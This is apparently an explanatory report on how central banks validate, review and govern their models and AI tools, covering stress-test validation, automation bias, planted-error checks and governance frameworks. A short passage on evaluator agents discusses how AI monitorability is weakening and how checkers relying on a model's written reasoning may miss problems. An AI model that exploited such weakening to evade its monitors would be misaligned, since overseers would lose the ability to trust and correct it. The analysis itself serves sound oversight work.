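| Expectations only | 4% |
| Both | 6% |

The forecast is 6%, which is four points above the starting value, and the method has to share out those four points. If energy prices come first, they add one point (from 2% to 3%), and expectations then add three. If expectations come first, they add two points, and energy prices then add two. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

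*energy prices: (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5 points*

*expectations: (3 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5 points*

The shares always add up to the full four points, so they are easy to chart. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. The Czech inflation forest has 72 indicators, which form more than 10²¹ combinations, so programs either use the structure of the trees to shorten the calculation or estimate the shares from a sample.

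A rate-setter could easily read too much into the result. Energy prices have a share of 1.5 points, but if they returned to their typical level, the forecast would fall by two points, from 6% to 4%. The shares divide up one forecast and do not show what the model would forecast with different inputs. They are an even worse guide to what inflation would do, since the model may have learned a coincidence.

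The shares also depend on how the program fills in missing values. Suppose two surveys of expectations always give the same figure, and the model uses only one of them. If the program fills in each survey independently of the other, the unused one gets a share of zero. If it uses the known survey to fill in the missing one, each gets half, because either one provides the same information. Both methods are common, so a chart of the shares is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

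A breakdown of how much each input contributed to a forecast looks just as neat when the forecast is wrong, so a sensible-looking chart is only weak evidence that the model works. Validators can still learn from the breakdown. If it shows that a model ranking banks by risk relies most on the date a bank filed its report, someone should find out why.

Language models are harder to explain, because a prompt may contain thousands of words whose meaning depends on one another. Staff can prompt the model to explain its output, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced that output. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, points out that explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that regulators might accept a less explainable model where it performs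 better, provided the bank manages the extra risk. This seems right for a tool that finds misplaced digits in a report, but it is harder to accept for one that helps decide which banks get a light examination, because a bank's managers and depositors may later ask for the reasons.

### What the written standards require, and of whom

Central banks have written more about how commercial banks should validate models than about how to validate their own. From 2011 the main American standard was SR 11-7, a letter the Fed issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the US Treasury that supervises national banks. In April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, which recommends a statement of purpose and effective challenge.

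The core of validation is the same in SR 11-7 and SR 26-2. Validators check whether a model's design makes sense, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use. Most of the changes in SR 26-2 give banks more freedom. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while under SR 26-2 the timing depends on the model and its use. The regulators now expect the guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Their definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods and leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules.

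The regulators also state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from SR 26-2, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the new approach as more principles-based. A critic could say that it lets a bank decide that most of the guidance does not apply and face no objection from regulators until something goes wrong.

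SR 26-2 covers AI but excludes generative AI and AI agents in a footnote, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore applies to a random forest that predicts loan defaults, but not to a language model that reads the borrowers' accounts and writes an opinion of them. The regulators leave each bank to determine the right controls for the excluded tools through its own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

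The exclusion has a practical justification, since rules for testing today's chatbots could soon be obsolete. But it leaves out the systems that validators most need advice on. They know how to backtest a regression but have no settled method for deciding whether a summary left out something important.

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The title follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" to mean roughly what is usually called AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that a bank could classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority people give it and how closely they oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Uses with greater consequences may call for more independent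 validation. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a person reviewed and approved the text.

The OCC's framework does not set expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But its way of ranking risks would suit a central bank well. For example, a simple formula that sorts community banks into risk tiers would need more validation than the newest chatbot that edits internal emails.

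The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The guide covers the models that commercial banks use, with the ECB's permission, to calculate how much capital they need. The ECB expects a bank to be able to explain such a model and to show that its performance justifies its complexity. The guide explains how the ECB interprets binding EU capital rules, but is not itself law. The ECB can refuse permission for a model that does not meet those rules.

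Central banks could also ask whether the benefits of their own models justify the complexity. For example, the Czech inflation forest is only modestly more accurate, so the range of outcomes it produces may be a better reason to accept its complexity.

The BIS's 2025 report on AI governance is one of the few documents addressed to central banks as users of AI. It recommends that they keep an inventory of AI tools, assess the risks of each and monitor them regularly, but its recommendations are not binding. The Federal Reserve has gone further with its stress-test models. After public consultation, it adopted a policy statement on them in 2019. In it, the Fed described validation as integral to the credibility of the test.

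| Document | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Commercial banks | Guidance, replaced in April 2026 |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Commercial banks, mainly those above $30 billion | Guidance with no enforceable standards |
| OCC framework (2026) | OCC examiners | Sets no expectations for banks |
| ECB guide (2025) | Commercial banks with internal capital models | Interprets binding EU rules |
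| *Managing explanations* (2025) | Financial regulators | Suggestions |
| BIS governance report (2025) | Central banks | Voluntary recommendations |
| Stress testing policy statement (2019) | The Fed itself | The Board's own policy |

### How the Fed validates its stress-test models

Every year the Fed estimates how much banks with at least $100 billion in assets would lose in a severe hypothetical recession, and it uses the result to help set their capital requirements. The Fed has a strong reason to check its models, because an error can make a bank hold billions of dollars in extra capital or leave it with too little.

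The Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) describes how the Fed checks its stress-test models. A System Model Validation group of full-time staff who do no stress-test modelling reviews every model each year. The group examines the model's performance, the soundness of its design, and the controls on building and running it, then decides whether anything needs fixing. A council of academics from outside the Fed advises on the validation programme, and the Board of Governors receives an annual report on model risk.

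The Federal Reserve says this approach reflects the standards it expects of commercial banks, and cites SR 11-7. It has since replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that no longer calls for a yearly review. If the validation group carries on as before, the Fed will hold its own stress-test models to a stricter standard than it recommends to banks.

The group's independence is limited because the director of the Board's supervision division oversees both the validators and the committee in charge of building and running the models. A director under pressure to publish results by the end of June might not welcome a finding in May that a model needs rebuilding. Nothing in the published account suggests that this has happened, and the outside council and the report to the Board provide some protection.

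Outside reviewers have found weaknesses too. According to the Federal Reserve's *Approach to Supervisory Model Development and Validation*, in 2015 the Fed's inspector general recommended improvements to the validators' staffing, their inventories of models and their communication with management. The Fed made all of them. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made five recommendations on model risk. Six years later the Fed was still working on two of them.

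Validators cannot check a stress-test model against actual losses, as they can check a nowcast against later data, because the recession in the test is hypothetical. They can compare the model with past downturns, other models and economic reasoning, but they cannot score its accuracy each year to find out whether it has gone wrong. Most AI tools in bank supervision have the same problem.

If a bank's figures are too poor to run a stress-test model on one of its portfolios, the Fed assigns that portfolio a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile of its estimates for other banks. This lets the test go ahead and gives the bank a good reason to send better figures. A supervisor using AI to rank banks could usefully do something similar by assuming that a missing figure is unfavourable, instead of letting the program fill in the average.

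Errors still get through. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) corrected its 2024 stress test results because of what it called modest errors in projected losses on corporate loans and mortgages. The corrections did not change the total fall in capital across the banks, but the Fed also had to correct the capital requirements it had announced for individual banks.

Banks have also changed the models by objecting to them. In September 2025 the Fed agreed to recalculate Morgan Stanley's capital requirement at the bank's request. The Federal Reserve (2026) then adjusted two models for all banks in the 2026 stress test, in line with that decision. One change lowered the assumed loss when certain corporate borrowers default. The test also assumes that a bank's largest trading partner defaults, and the other change meant that this partner could no longer be a highly rated government. Banks have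 a strong motive, and the expert staff, to find mistakes that make their requirements too high, but no motive to report mistakes that make them too low. A model that changes only when banks complain will therefore drift towards leniency.

Publishing the models lets people with other interests check them too. Federal Reserve staff asked the Board to open the models to public comment in an October 2025 memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025). The Fed has since posted documentation for its models of credit, market and operational risk, listed in its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* (2026). Campbell reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) that the Board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to seek comments on scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years.

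The two-year averaging of stress test results starts in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment, according to 鲍's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Fed expects averaging to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. A cut of half is what would follow if yearly results vary independently, because each new result replaces the one from two years earlier and moves the average by half the difference between them. Averaging makes requirements steadier but does not make the models more accurate, since a model that understates losses by 10% every year will still understate them by 10% on average.

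Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test. Banks that know the models can move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, as Goodhart's law would predict. The Fed has to weigh this risk against the benefit of outsiders finding errors in the models, and it will not know for some years which effect is larger.

The ECB also publishes reviews of its own inflation projections. After the inflation surge that began in 2021, its staff traced a large part of their forecast errors to energy prices, which rose far more than they had assumed. Such a review tests the whole projection, including the judgement that staff add to the models' results. If experienced economists correct a poor model's forecasts by hand every quarter, the problem could go unnoticed until they leave or stop making those corrections.

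## Which decisions stay with people, and does human review work?

Central bank officials broadly agree that AI may prepare a decision but a person should make it. This leaves open how much the person adds. Forecasting records suggest that expert judgement helps only in some circumstances, and experiments in medicine and elsewhere show that reviewers often fail to correct a machine's mistakes.

### What officials reserve for people

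Piero Cipollone of the ECB's Executive Board thinks judgement, responsibility and decisions should remain human, according to Vanderhulst's *Piero Cipollone believes that AI presents both potential and risks for economy*. The reserve managers in OMFIF's working group take the same view of their own work. Machado, an ECB representative on the Supervisory Board, goes a little further in the speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (2025). For any output that materially affects a bank, Machado wants human judgement at the heart of the process and "not merely 'in the loop'".

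None of these statements lists the decisions reserved for people, but the law specifies who must make many of them. The table combines those legal rules with what the tools described in earlier sections do.

| Work | Who decides | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Setting interest rates | Committee members, by vote | Nowcasts, ranges of outcomes, summaries |
| Emergency lending by the Fed | The Board of Governors, with the Treasury secretary's approval for broad programmes | Warnings of market stress |
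| Penalties on a bank by the ECB | The Supervisory Board and the Governing Council | Searches of the bank's documents |
| Rating a bank at the Fed | Examiners and their managers | A model's result to compare with the rating |
| How closely to examine a small bank | Supervisors, guided partly by a model | The bank's risk tier |
| Finding documents, flagging odd figures | Software, with staff checking the results | Most of the work |

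The choice of how closely to examine a bank is the hardest to classify, because no one formally decides to leave a weak bank alone. If a model puts the bank in a low tier, the people who would have rated or penalised it may never learn that there was a decision to make. Heimdall, the ECB's tool for assessing board appointments, highlights passages for review. Machado says that it only helps prepare decisions and does not make them, but a busy supervisor will probably read the highlighted passages first and the rest quickly, if at all.

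### Assistants and agents

The BIS distinguishes "copilots", which help staff who stay directly in control, from AI agents, which do the work while staff oversee them. *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as ends of a continuum. An economist might ask a copilot for code, run the code and look at the data before making a forecast. An agent could do all of this with minimal human oversight.

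An economist using a copilot has several chances to notice that a series looks wrong, but one using an agent may see only the final number. Bell and colleagues similarly say that people using copilots may spot data errors as they work, while an agent might not recover from a broken web link or a changed format.

Bell and colleagues still want a "human in the loop" to interpret an agent's findings and make high-level decisions. The term usually means that a person must review or approve an AI output before anyone acts on it. The Federal Reserve Board uses it more loosely in the AI plan it published in October 2025. Under the plan's "human-in-the-loop" policies, experts evaluate AI *use cases* before use, which is closer to validation than to review. If the use case were "summarise banks' letters", for example, one evaluation could cover thousands of summaries that no expert ever compares with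 the originals. According to the plan, "supervisor and evaluator agents" will also help detect inaccurate or invented content.

### What a signature can and cannot satisfy

The simplest argument for reserving a decision for people is legal authority. Congress gave votes on interest rates to the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, so a program cannot cast one. But this argument only establishes who has to decide, since a member's vote counts whether they spent a week on the briefing papers or two minutes on an AI summary of them.

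A better argument is that people can consider facts the system does not have. For example, a supervisor may have noticed in a meeting that a bank's finance director could not explain its hedges. Machado argues that supervision has no well-defined target function to optimise and needs intuition based on experience. But human review works only if the reviewer has a source of information besides the system's output. A supervisor who reads only an AI summary of 400 pages has less information than the system had, and is in a poor position to correct it.

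Responsibility is harder to assess. An official who knows that legislators can question them and a court can overturn their decision has a reason to check carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to over-rely on machines seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But holding officials responsible for errors they had no time or means to find only determines whom to blame. The public may also care who decides. In a survey the BIS cites, US households trusted generative AI less than services run by people, especially in banking and public policy. They would probably not be much reassured if an official spent only thirty seconds on each AI recommendation before approving it.

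The last argument is that people affected by a decision should get reasons for it, which the law often requires. Language models now write reasons fluently, so it matters whether the supervisor decides before the model drafts them. A supervisor who decides that a bank needs more capital and then has a model draft the letter is still giving their own reasons. But if the model also recommends the decision, the supervisor may sign an argument that no person made. Machado says that supervisors must always have ready access to the reasoning behind a tool's output, but a language model's own explanation does not guarantee that.

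### Does staff judgement improve forecasts?

Economists routinely adjust their models' output, and they can eventually check against outcomes whether the adjustments made it more accurate. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's published forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those that several models would have made. The published forecasts combine models with the judgement of staff and of the rate-setting committee. The table divides each model's root mean squared error by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

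| Forecast and rival model | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GDP growth, autoregression | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth, COMPASS | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth, COMPASS | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment, autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

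COMPASS, the Bank's main structural model, is used here without staff adjustments. For growth and inflation in the current quarter, the models' errors were about three times the Bank's. The Bank credits staff judgement with making its short-term growth forecasts much more accurate during the pandemic. This is plausible, since an autoregression uses only past growth, while staff knew that the government had closed the shops. But staff also used monthly figures and business surveys, so the difference in errors reflects fresher data as well as judgement.

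At two and three years, the Bank's advantage in forecasting growth and inflation disappears. COMPASS even did slightly better on inflation, but it was unfairly helped by hindsight. The Bank tested an updated version whose treatment of energy reflects lessons from the recent price surge, and nobody had those lessons when the Bank made its forecasts.

The Bank's unemployment forecasts show how inside knowledge can mislead. Its typical error for the current quarter was 0.8 percentage points over the whole decade but 0.2 points in both 2015–19 and 2022–25, so the pandemic years account for most of it. The Bank assumed that the government would end its wage support scheme on the announced date, but the government kept extending it. An autoregression, which uses no information about government schemes, had less than a third of the Bank's error.

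For the ECB, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, instead compare staff projections with a survey of private forecasters and with forecasts derived from market prices. The survey's error was 16% smaller than the staff's for the current quarter, when private forecasters had slightly later information, and equal to it a year ahead. Nearly all the differences were statistically insignificant. But private forecasters and traders use judgement too, so the comparison mostly shows that the ECB's experts are about as good as other experts. Some of the staff's errors also had little to do with judgement. Staff take their assumed path of oil prices from markets, and their typical error would have been over 15% smaller if they had known the actual path.

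Studies outside these two banks have had mixed results. *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts Using a Large Realtime Dataset* (Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright, 2009) found that Fed staff forecast inflation better than statistical methods did. For growth, the staff had little advantage beyond knowing more about the current state of the economy. *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?* (Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell, 2021) measured judgement as the gap between British professional forecasters' predictions and those of statistical models. Judgement about the central forecast tended to help at short horizons, but other adjustments did not always do so. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) examined 23 years of forecasts that Bloomberg collected for US growth in the quarter just ended, and found that judgement did not seem to improve accuracy.

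Human judgement is probably most useful for forecasting the present and near future, and when something has happened that the data do not yet contain. This supports keeping people involved in a crisis. It gives much weaker support to letting staff adjust three-year-ahead forecasts. However, in the Czech live test, a forest model with no human intervention roughly tied with economists even for the near term.

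A central bank could test staff adjustments more cleanly by saving the model's forecast before anyone changes it. Suppose the model forecasts 3.0% inflation, staff raise this to 3.4%, and inflation turns out to be 3.3%. The adjustment has cut the error from 0.3 percentage points to 0.1. With a few dozen such records, the bank could find out which kinds of adjustment help. Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair, recommended keeping detailed records like these in a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, which *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) discusses. They would be just as useful for supervisors who overrule an AI tool.

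### Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a breast cancer screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with a suggested rating from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%. The comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so part of the difference in accuracy between scans with correct and wrong suggestions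 may come from the help that the correct ones gave.

Other experiments find a smaller problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, AI advice improved overall performance, and automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to tell. The researchers suspect that time pressure made the resulting errors worse.

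The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial explanation for such differences. Several of the studies that found automation bias used online workers, who are paid by the task and have no stake in the answer. Three studies in which experts did a task from their real jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four more found none. The mammography result is a reason not to rely too heavily on this pattern, since those readers were also experts doing a familiar task.

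None of these experiments tested economists or bank examiners. Examiners are experts with a stake in the result, which should help. But according to the survey, predicting an outcome is a harder kind of task that can increase automation bias, and ranking banks by their risk of failure is a task of this kind. Examiners with many letters due may also have a reason to rush, as online workers paid by the task do.

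The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many review screens create this extra work by letting the user approve with one click but requiring a written paragraph to object.

The label "AI" may not be the main problem, however. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave participants medical advice written by people and said that some of it came from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever its supposed source. A wrong draft from a junior colleague may therefore mislead a senior supervisor too, although an AI can produce many more drafts than a junior colleague can.

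### When review adds errors

People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. One group followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, which may be the greater danger when a model ranks banks.

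Human review can do more harm than good if reviewers reject correct advice. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 letters from banks into urgent and not urgent, and reviewers catch half of its mistakes but also change 5% of its correct labels.

| | Accurate tool | Poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before review | 40 | 200 |
| Mistakes corrected | 20 | 100 |
| Correct labels changed by mistake | 48 | 40 |
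| Wrong labels after review | 68 | 140 |

The same reviewers improve the poor tool's results but make the accurate tool's results worse. Reviewing the accurate tool's output would reduce errors only if they changed fewer than about 2% of the correct labels. The table counts all mistakes equally, though missing an urgent letter is probably worse than a false alarm. Even so, requiring a person to check everything does not by itself improve the results.

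The BIS reports that false alarms often make up 95% or more of banks' money-laundering alerts, mostly from systems with fixed rules. At that rate, a reviewer who dismissed every alert would be right at least 95% of the time but would never catch a launderer.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies can then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool and blame front-line staff for its errors. Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

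This seems right about tools whose mistakes a reviewer cannot see. If a ranking model puts a weak bank in the low-risk tier, the supervisor has nothing to compare that rating with. It is less convincing for a search tool that links each answer to a page, since an examiner can open the page and check. Green's standard could also keep out a useful tool if officials applied it only to AI. The pathologists did better with AI advice than without it, even though it sometimes misled them. Few central banks have tested how many errors their staff make unaided.

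### Agents that check other agents

The Fed's plan does not describe how its evaluator agents will work. In a common design, a second model receives a draft and its source documents and lists every claim that the documents do not support. It can check each citation in a thousand summaries, which no team of examiners would have time to do. But if the drafting and evaluator agents run on the same foundation model, they may make the same errors. A human reviewer who knows that a draft has already passed one check may also read it less carefully.

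The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor advanced models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than expected. A central bank that relies on one agent to check another may therefore catch fewer problems as it moves to newer models, especially if the checker depends on the other agent's written reasoning.

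Machado worries about a longer version of this chain, in which banks use AI to write their reports and supervisors use AI to read them. Both systems could work smoothly while the real risks stay hidden. The ECB's remedies are to sample raw data, compare what a bank reports with independent indicators and question anything that looks too neat. For example, if a bank's report describes its property loans as sound, an inspector can pull thirty loan files and look up recent sale prices nearby. These checks are slow, but they give the inspector evidence that neither AI system produced.

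### Making review more than a signature

The most direct protection against automation bias is for reviewers to reach their own view before seeing the model's result. For example, an examiner would record a rating of 2, then see the model's rating of 4 and have to explain the difference. An examiner who saw the 4 first might look only for reasons to agree with it. Independent review takes up much of the time the tool was meant to save, so a supervisor might require it for every decision with serious consequences and for a random sample of the rest.

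Managers can also plant errors to measure what share of mistakes reviewers catch. Airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of bags. Suppose staff plant 20 mistakes among a tool's summaries and reviewers catch 14, which is 70%. If the reviewers also corrected 35 real mistakes, the best estimate of the real total is 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50, so about 15 got through. With only 20 planted mistakes, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which puts the number of real mistakes missed between about 6 and 38. The planted mistakes also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and someone must remove every one before the summaries go any further.

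Regularly planting errors also helps reviewers by making mistakes less rare. People searching for something rare tend to miss it, and a reviewer of a very accurate tool is doing that kind of search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30% when they appeared in one image in a hundred.

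Reviewers should record their reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding. If only overrides need a written reason, agreeing becomes the easy option. The reason can be short, such as "checked the capital figure against the March return". A manager can later check how often reviewers override the tool and compare those overrides with what happened. If a reviewer has approved 500 outputs in a row, either the tool is extremely good or the reviewer has stopped reading. Planting errors in some outputs would show whether the reviewer is still checking them.

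Human review works only if reviewers have enough time. If a tool drafts 30 letters a day and a careful review of each takes 40 minutes, the review takes 20 hours, or about a full day's work for three people. A central bank that assigns one person has in effect decided that most letters will get only a glance. It could instead send fewer letters, or have someone review a random sample in depth and publish the number of errors inside the bank. Brazil's ADAM screens far too many borrowers for supervisors to review them all, so they can check only the short list it produces and a sample of the borrowers it left out.

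Review also depends on skills that people may lose. Machado warns that staff who routinely accept AI output could eventually lose the ability to challenge it, and the ECB is responding with training and a culture of "respectful mutual challenge". There is some evidence for this concern in medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports that experienced Polish doctors, in examinations without AI, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the tool may not explain the whole drop.

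Training alone may not preserve examiners' skills, because they keep a skill by using it. They could handle one file in ten without the AI tool, from the first document to the draft finding. The central bank could also use these files to measure how many problems examiners find unaided, which it needs to know to judge whether they do better with the tool.

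## Who inside a central bank is responsible for its AI?

A supervisor who approves an AI summary usually did not choose the tool, test it or sign the contract with its supplier. On paper, the unit that uses a tool is responsible for it, a risk unit challenges that unit, and auditors check both. US agencies must apply extra controls to AI whose output is a principal basis for important decisions, but the Federal Reserve Board has put none of its tools in that class. When a central bank buys a model, some control passes to the supplier and to the government that regulates the supplier.

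### One tool and three lines of defence

Suppose a team of bank supervisors wants to buy a tool that reads banks' internal audit reports and lists the problems the banks have not fixed. The team's manager is the first line of defence. The BIS advises central banks to make the first line responsible for the risks in an AI tool's output, so the manager cannot leave those risks to the technology department. The manager writes down what the tool is for, which documents it will receive and what could go wrong, then arranges tests and training. After release, the manager watches for data drift, a change in the incoming documents that makes the old test results less relevant. For example, banks might start using AI to write their audit reports.

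The second line controls risks across the whole institution. It includes risk managers, compliance officers, security staff and, usually, independent validators. They set the method for assessing risks and challenge the manager's assessment. For example, the manager may have rated the risk as low because a supervisor will read every list. A risk officer could reply that the supervisor cannot see a problem the tool left out, and require the team to read ten full reports a week. A security officer could discover that the supplier stores prompts for 30 days, and withhold approval until the contract changes.

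Internal audit, the third line, should not take part in the approval, because it would later have to judge its own decision. A year after release, an auditor might ask for records of the weekly checks and find that the team had stopped doing them in March. The auditor would report this to the institution's leaders and ask why the second line had not noticed.

The second line is the part most likely to fail. The BIS wants it both to help the first line decide whether a tool fits the institution's risk appetite and to challenge the first line's assessment. A risk officer who helped write the assessment is in a poor position to challenge it. Also, if only the team that wants the tool understands how it works, the second line may do little more than check that the forms are complete.

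None of the three lines can oversee a tool that staff never declare. The BIS calls the use of such tools "shadow AI" and suggests looking for it in network traffic. That would catch an economist who uses a public chatbot on an office computer, but probably not one who photographs a page with a private phone and uploads it to a chatbot from there.

### Advice from seven central banks

Risk managers from the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States wrote the BIS's non-binding guidance on AI governance, published in January 2025. The group found no entirely new way to manage AI risk and recommended adapting the methods central banks already use.

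The report sorts the risks into eight categories: strategic, operational, information security, technology systems, suppliers, models, environmental and social effects, and reputation. One of its examples of a technology risk is a tool that only needs to read documents but mistakenly also receives permission to delete them. The categories overlap. If a supplier leaks the draft rating of a bank, the leak is a supplier, security and legal risk, and it will also damage the central bank's reputation. A central bank that gives each category to a different office still needs one person in charge of the incident.

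The BIS advises central banks to start by using AI in non-critical internal processes until they have assessed and controlled the risks. They can practise on something harmless, such as a chatbot that answers staff questions about holidays, but they can infer little from its success about how well a model would rank banks by risk. A routine task may also involve secret material, such as translating a letter about a bank's losses.

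A tool can also become critical after its approval. The BIS warns that accurate and useful models could quickly become key parts of a central bank's work. Suppose supervisors first use the audit-report tool as an optional reference, and two years later the team has lost the staff who used to read the reports. The team now depends on the tool, though nobody approved it for that role. A simple safeguard would be to give each approval an expiry date or a maximum number of users, so that growing dependence leads to a new review.

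The report then recommends ten actions:

| Action | What it asks in practice |
|---|---|
| Set up an AI committee | Senior people from several disciplines oversee AI; an existing committee can take on the job |
| Define principles for responsible use | The committee states its approach clearly enough to guide individual decisions |
| Establish a framework and update existing guidance | Staff assess every proposed AI project against the same criteria |
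| Keep an inventory of tools | The institution knows which AI it has and can monitor it |
| Map tools and stakeholders | For each process that might use AI, staff identify the users, data providers and suppliers |
| Assess risks and controls in detail | Legal, security and risk staff decide which controls must exist before testing or release |
| Monitor regularly | The second line checks performance, bias, data drift and compliance, and reports to the committee |
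| Report anomalies and incidents | The committee learns what went wrong and which controls need improving |
| Develop staff skills | Everyone gets basic training, and some get specialist training |
| Keep reviewing the framework | The institution changes its rules as the technology and its own record of incidents change |

The inventory probably brings the most benefit for the effort. If a supplier announces that it will withdraw a model next month, a central bank with a good inventory needs only a few minutes to find every process that uses it. Incident reports are harder to get because they depend on people admitting mistakes. An analyst whose tool dropped an important finding may prefer to correct the summary quietly, and other teams will then make the same mistake.

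The report also gives examples of practices to ban, such as skipping the review of an AI-generated document because publication is urgent, training generative models on sensitive information, and using such tools in critical processes before calibrating them well. These bans are more useful than a principle such as "be responsible" because employees can tell whether they are breaking them. The BIS goes too far in telling central banks to use only "explicable" AI outcomes, which, taken literally, would exclude most text from language models. Elsewhere the report treats such text as a draft for an expert to check, which is more workable.

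If twelve people on a committee approve a tool together, each can later say that the others were satisfied. The report does not address this drawback, and it gives no evidence that central banks with such committees have fewer failures.

The BIS group wants senior managers to decide how much AI risk they will accept before they adopt any AI. The OCC has moved away from this idea in its advice to examiners of commercial banks. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not want to make banks define a separate appetite for it. The OCC's approach seems better because a central bank can accept many more mistakes from a chatbot that answers questions about holidays than from a model that ranks banks, so a single limit for AI would be wrong for at least one of them.

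### The Federal Reserve Board's programme

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors started an AI programme under its chief operating officer in early 2024 and appointed a chief AI officer to lead it. The chief data officer's office took over strategic oversight in late 2025. The Federal Reserve described these arrangements in its October 2025 AI plan.

Two groups run the programme. The AI Program Team, made up of senior and supporting staff, administers the Board's AI policy, keeps the inventory and approves uses. The AI Enablement Working Group has members from across the Board's divisions and its main compliance offices. A separate Technology Oversight Committee, which the chief operating officer co-chairs, reviews large investments in AI.

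Anyone who uses AI in the Board's work must describe the use to the programme. The programme's team checks whether the policy permits it and decides what further review it needs. The policy also covers the bank supervision and other work that the Board delegates to the regional Reserve Banks. It does not cover the Reserve Banks' own work, which presumably includes much of the research they do for their presidents before a rate meeting.

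The strictest controls are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It sets rules for AI in federal agencies, including independent regulators. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, such as civil rights, access to credit or public safety.

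The Board applies the definition in three steps. Reviewers first consider whether the use is only experimental, such as research or a test of what a model can do. If not, they compare it with 15 purposes that Vought presumes to be high-impact, which range from controlling traffic to deciding who gets a federal loan. Finally, they consider whether the use meets the definition.

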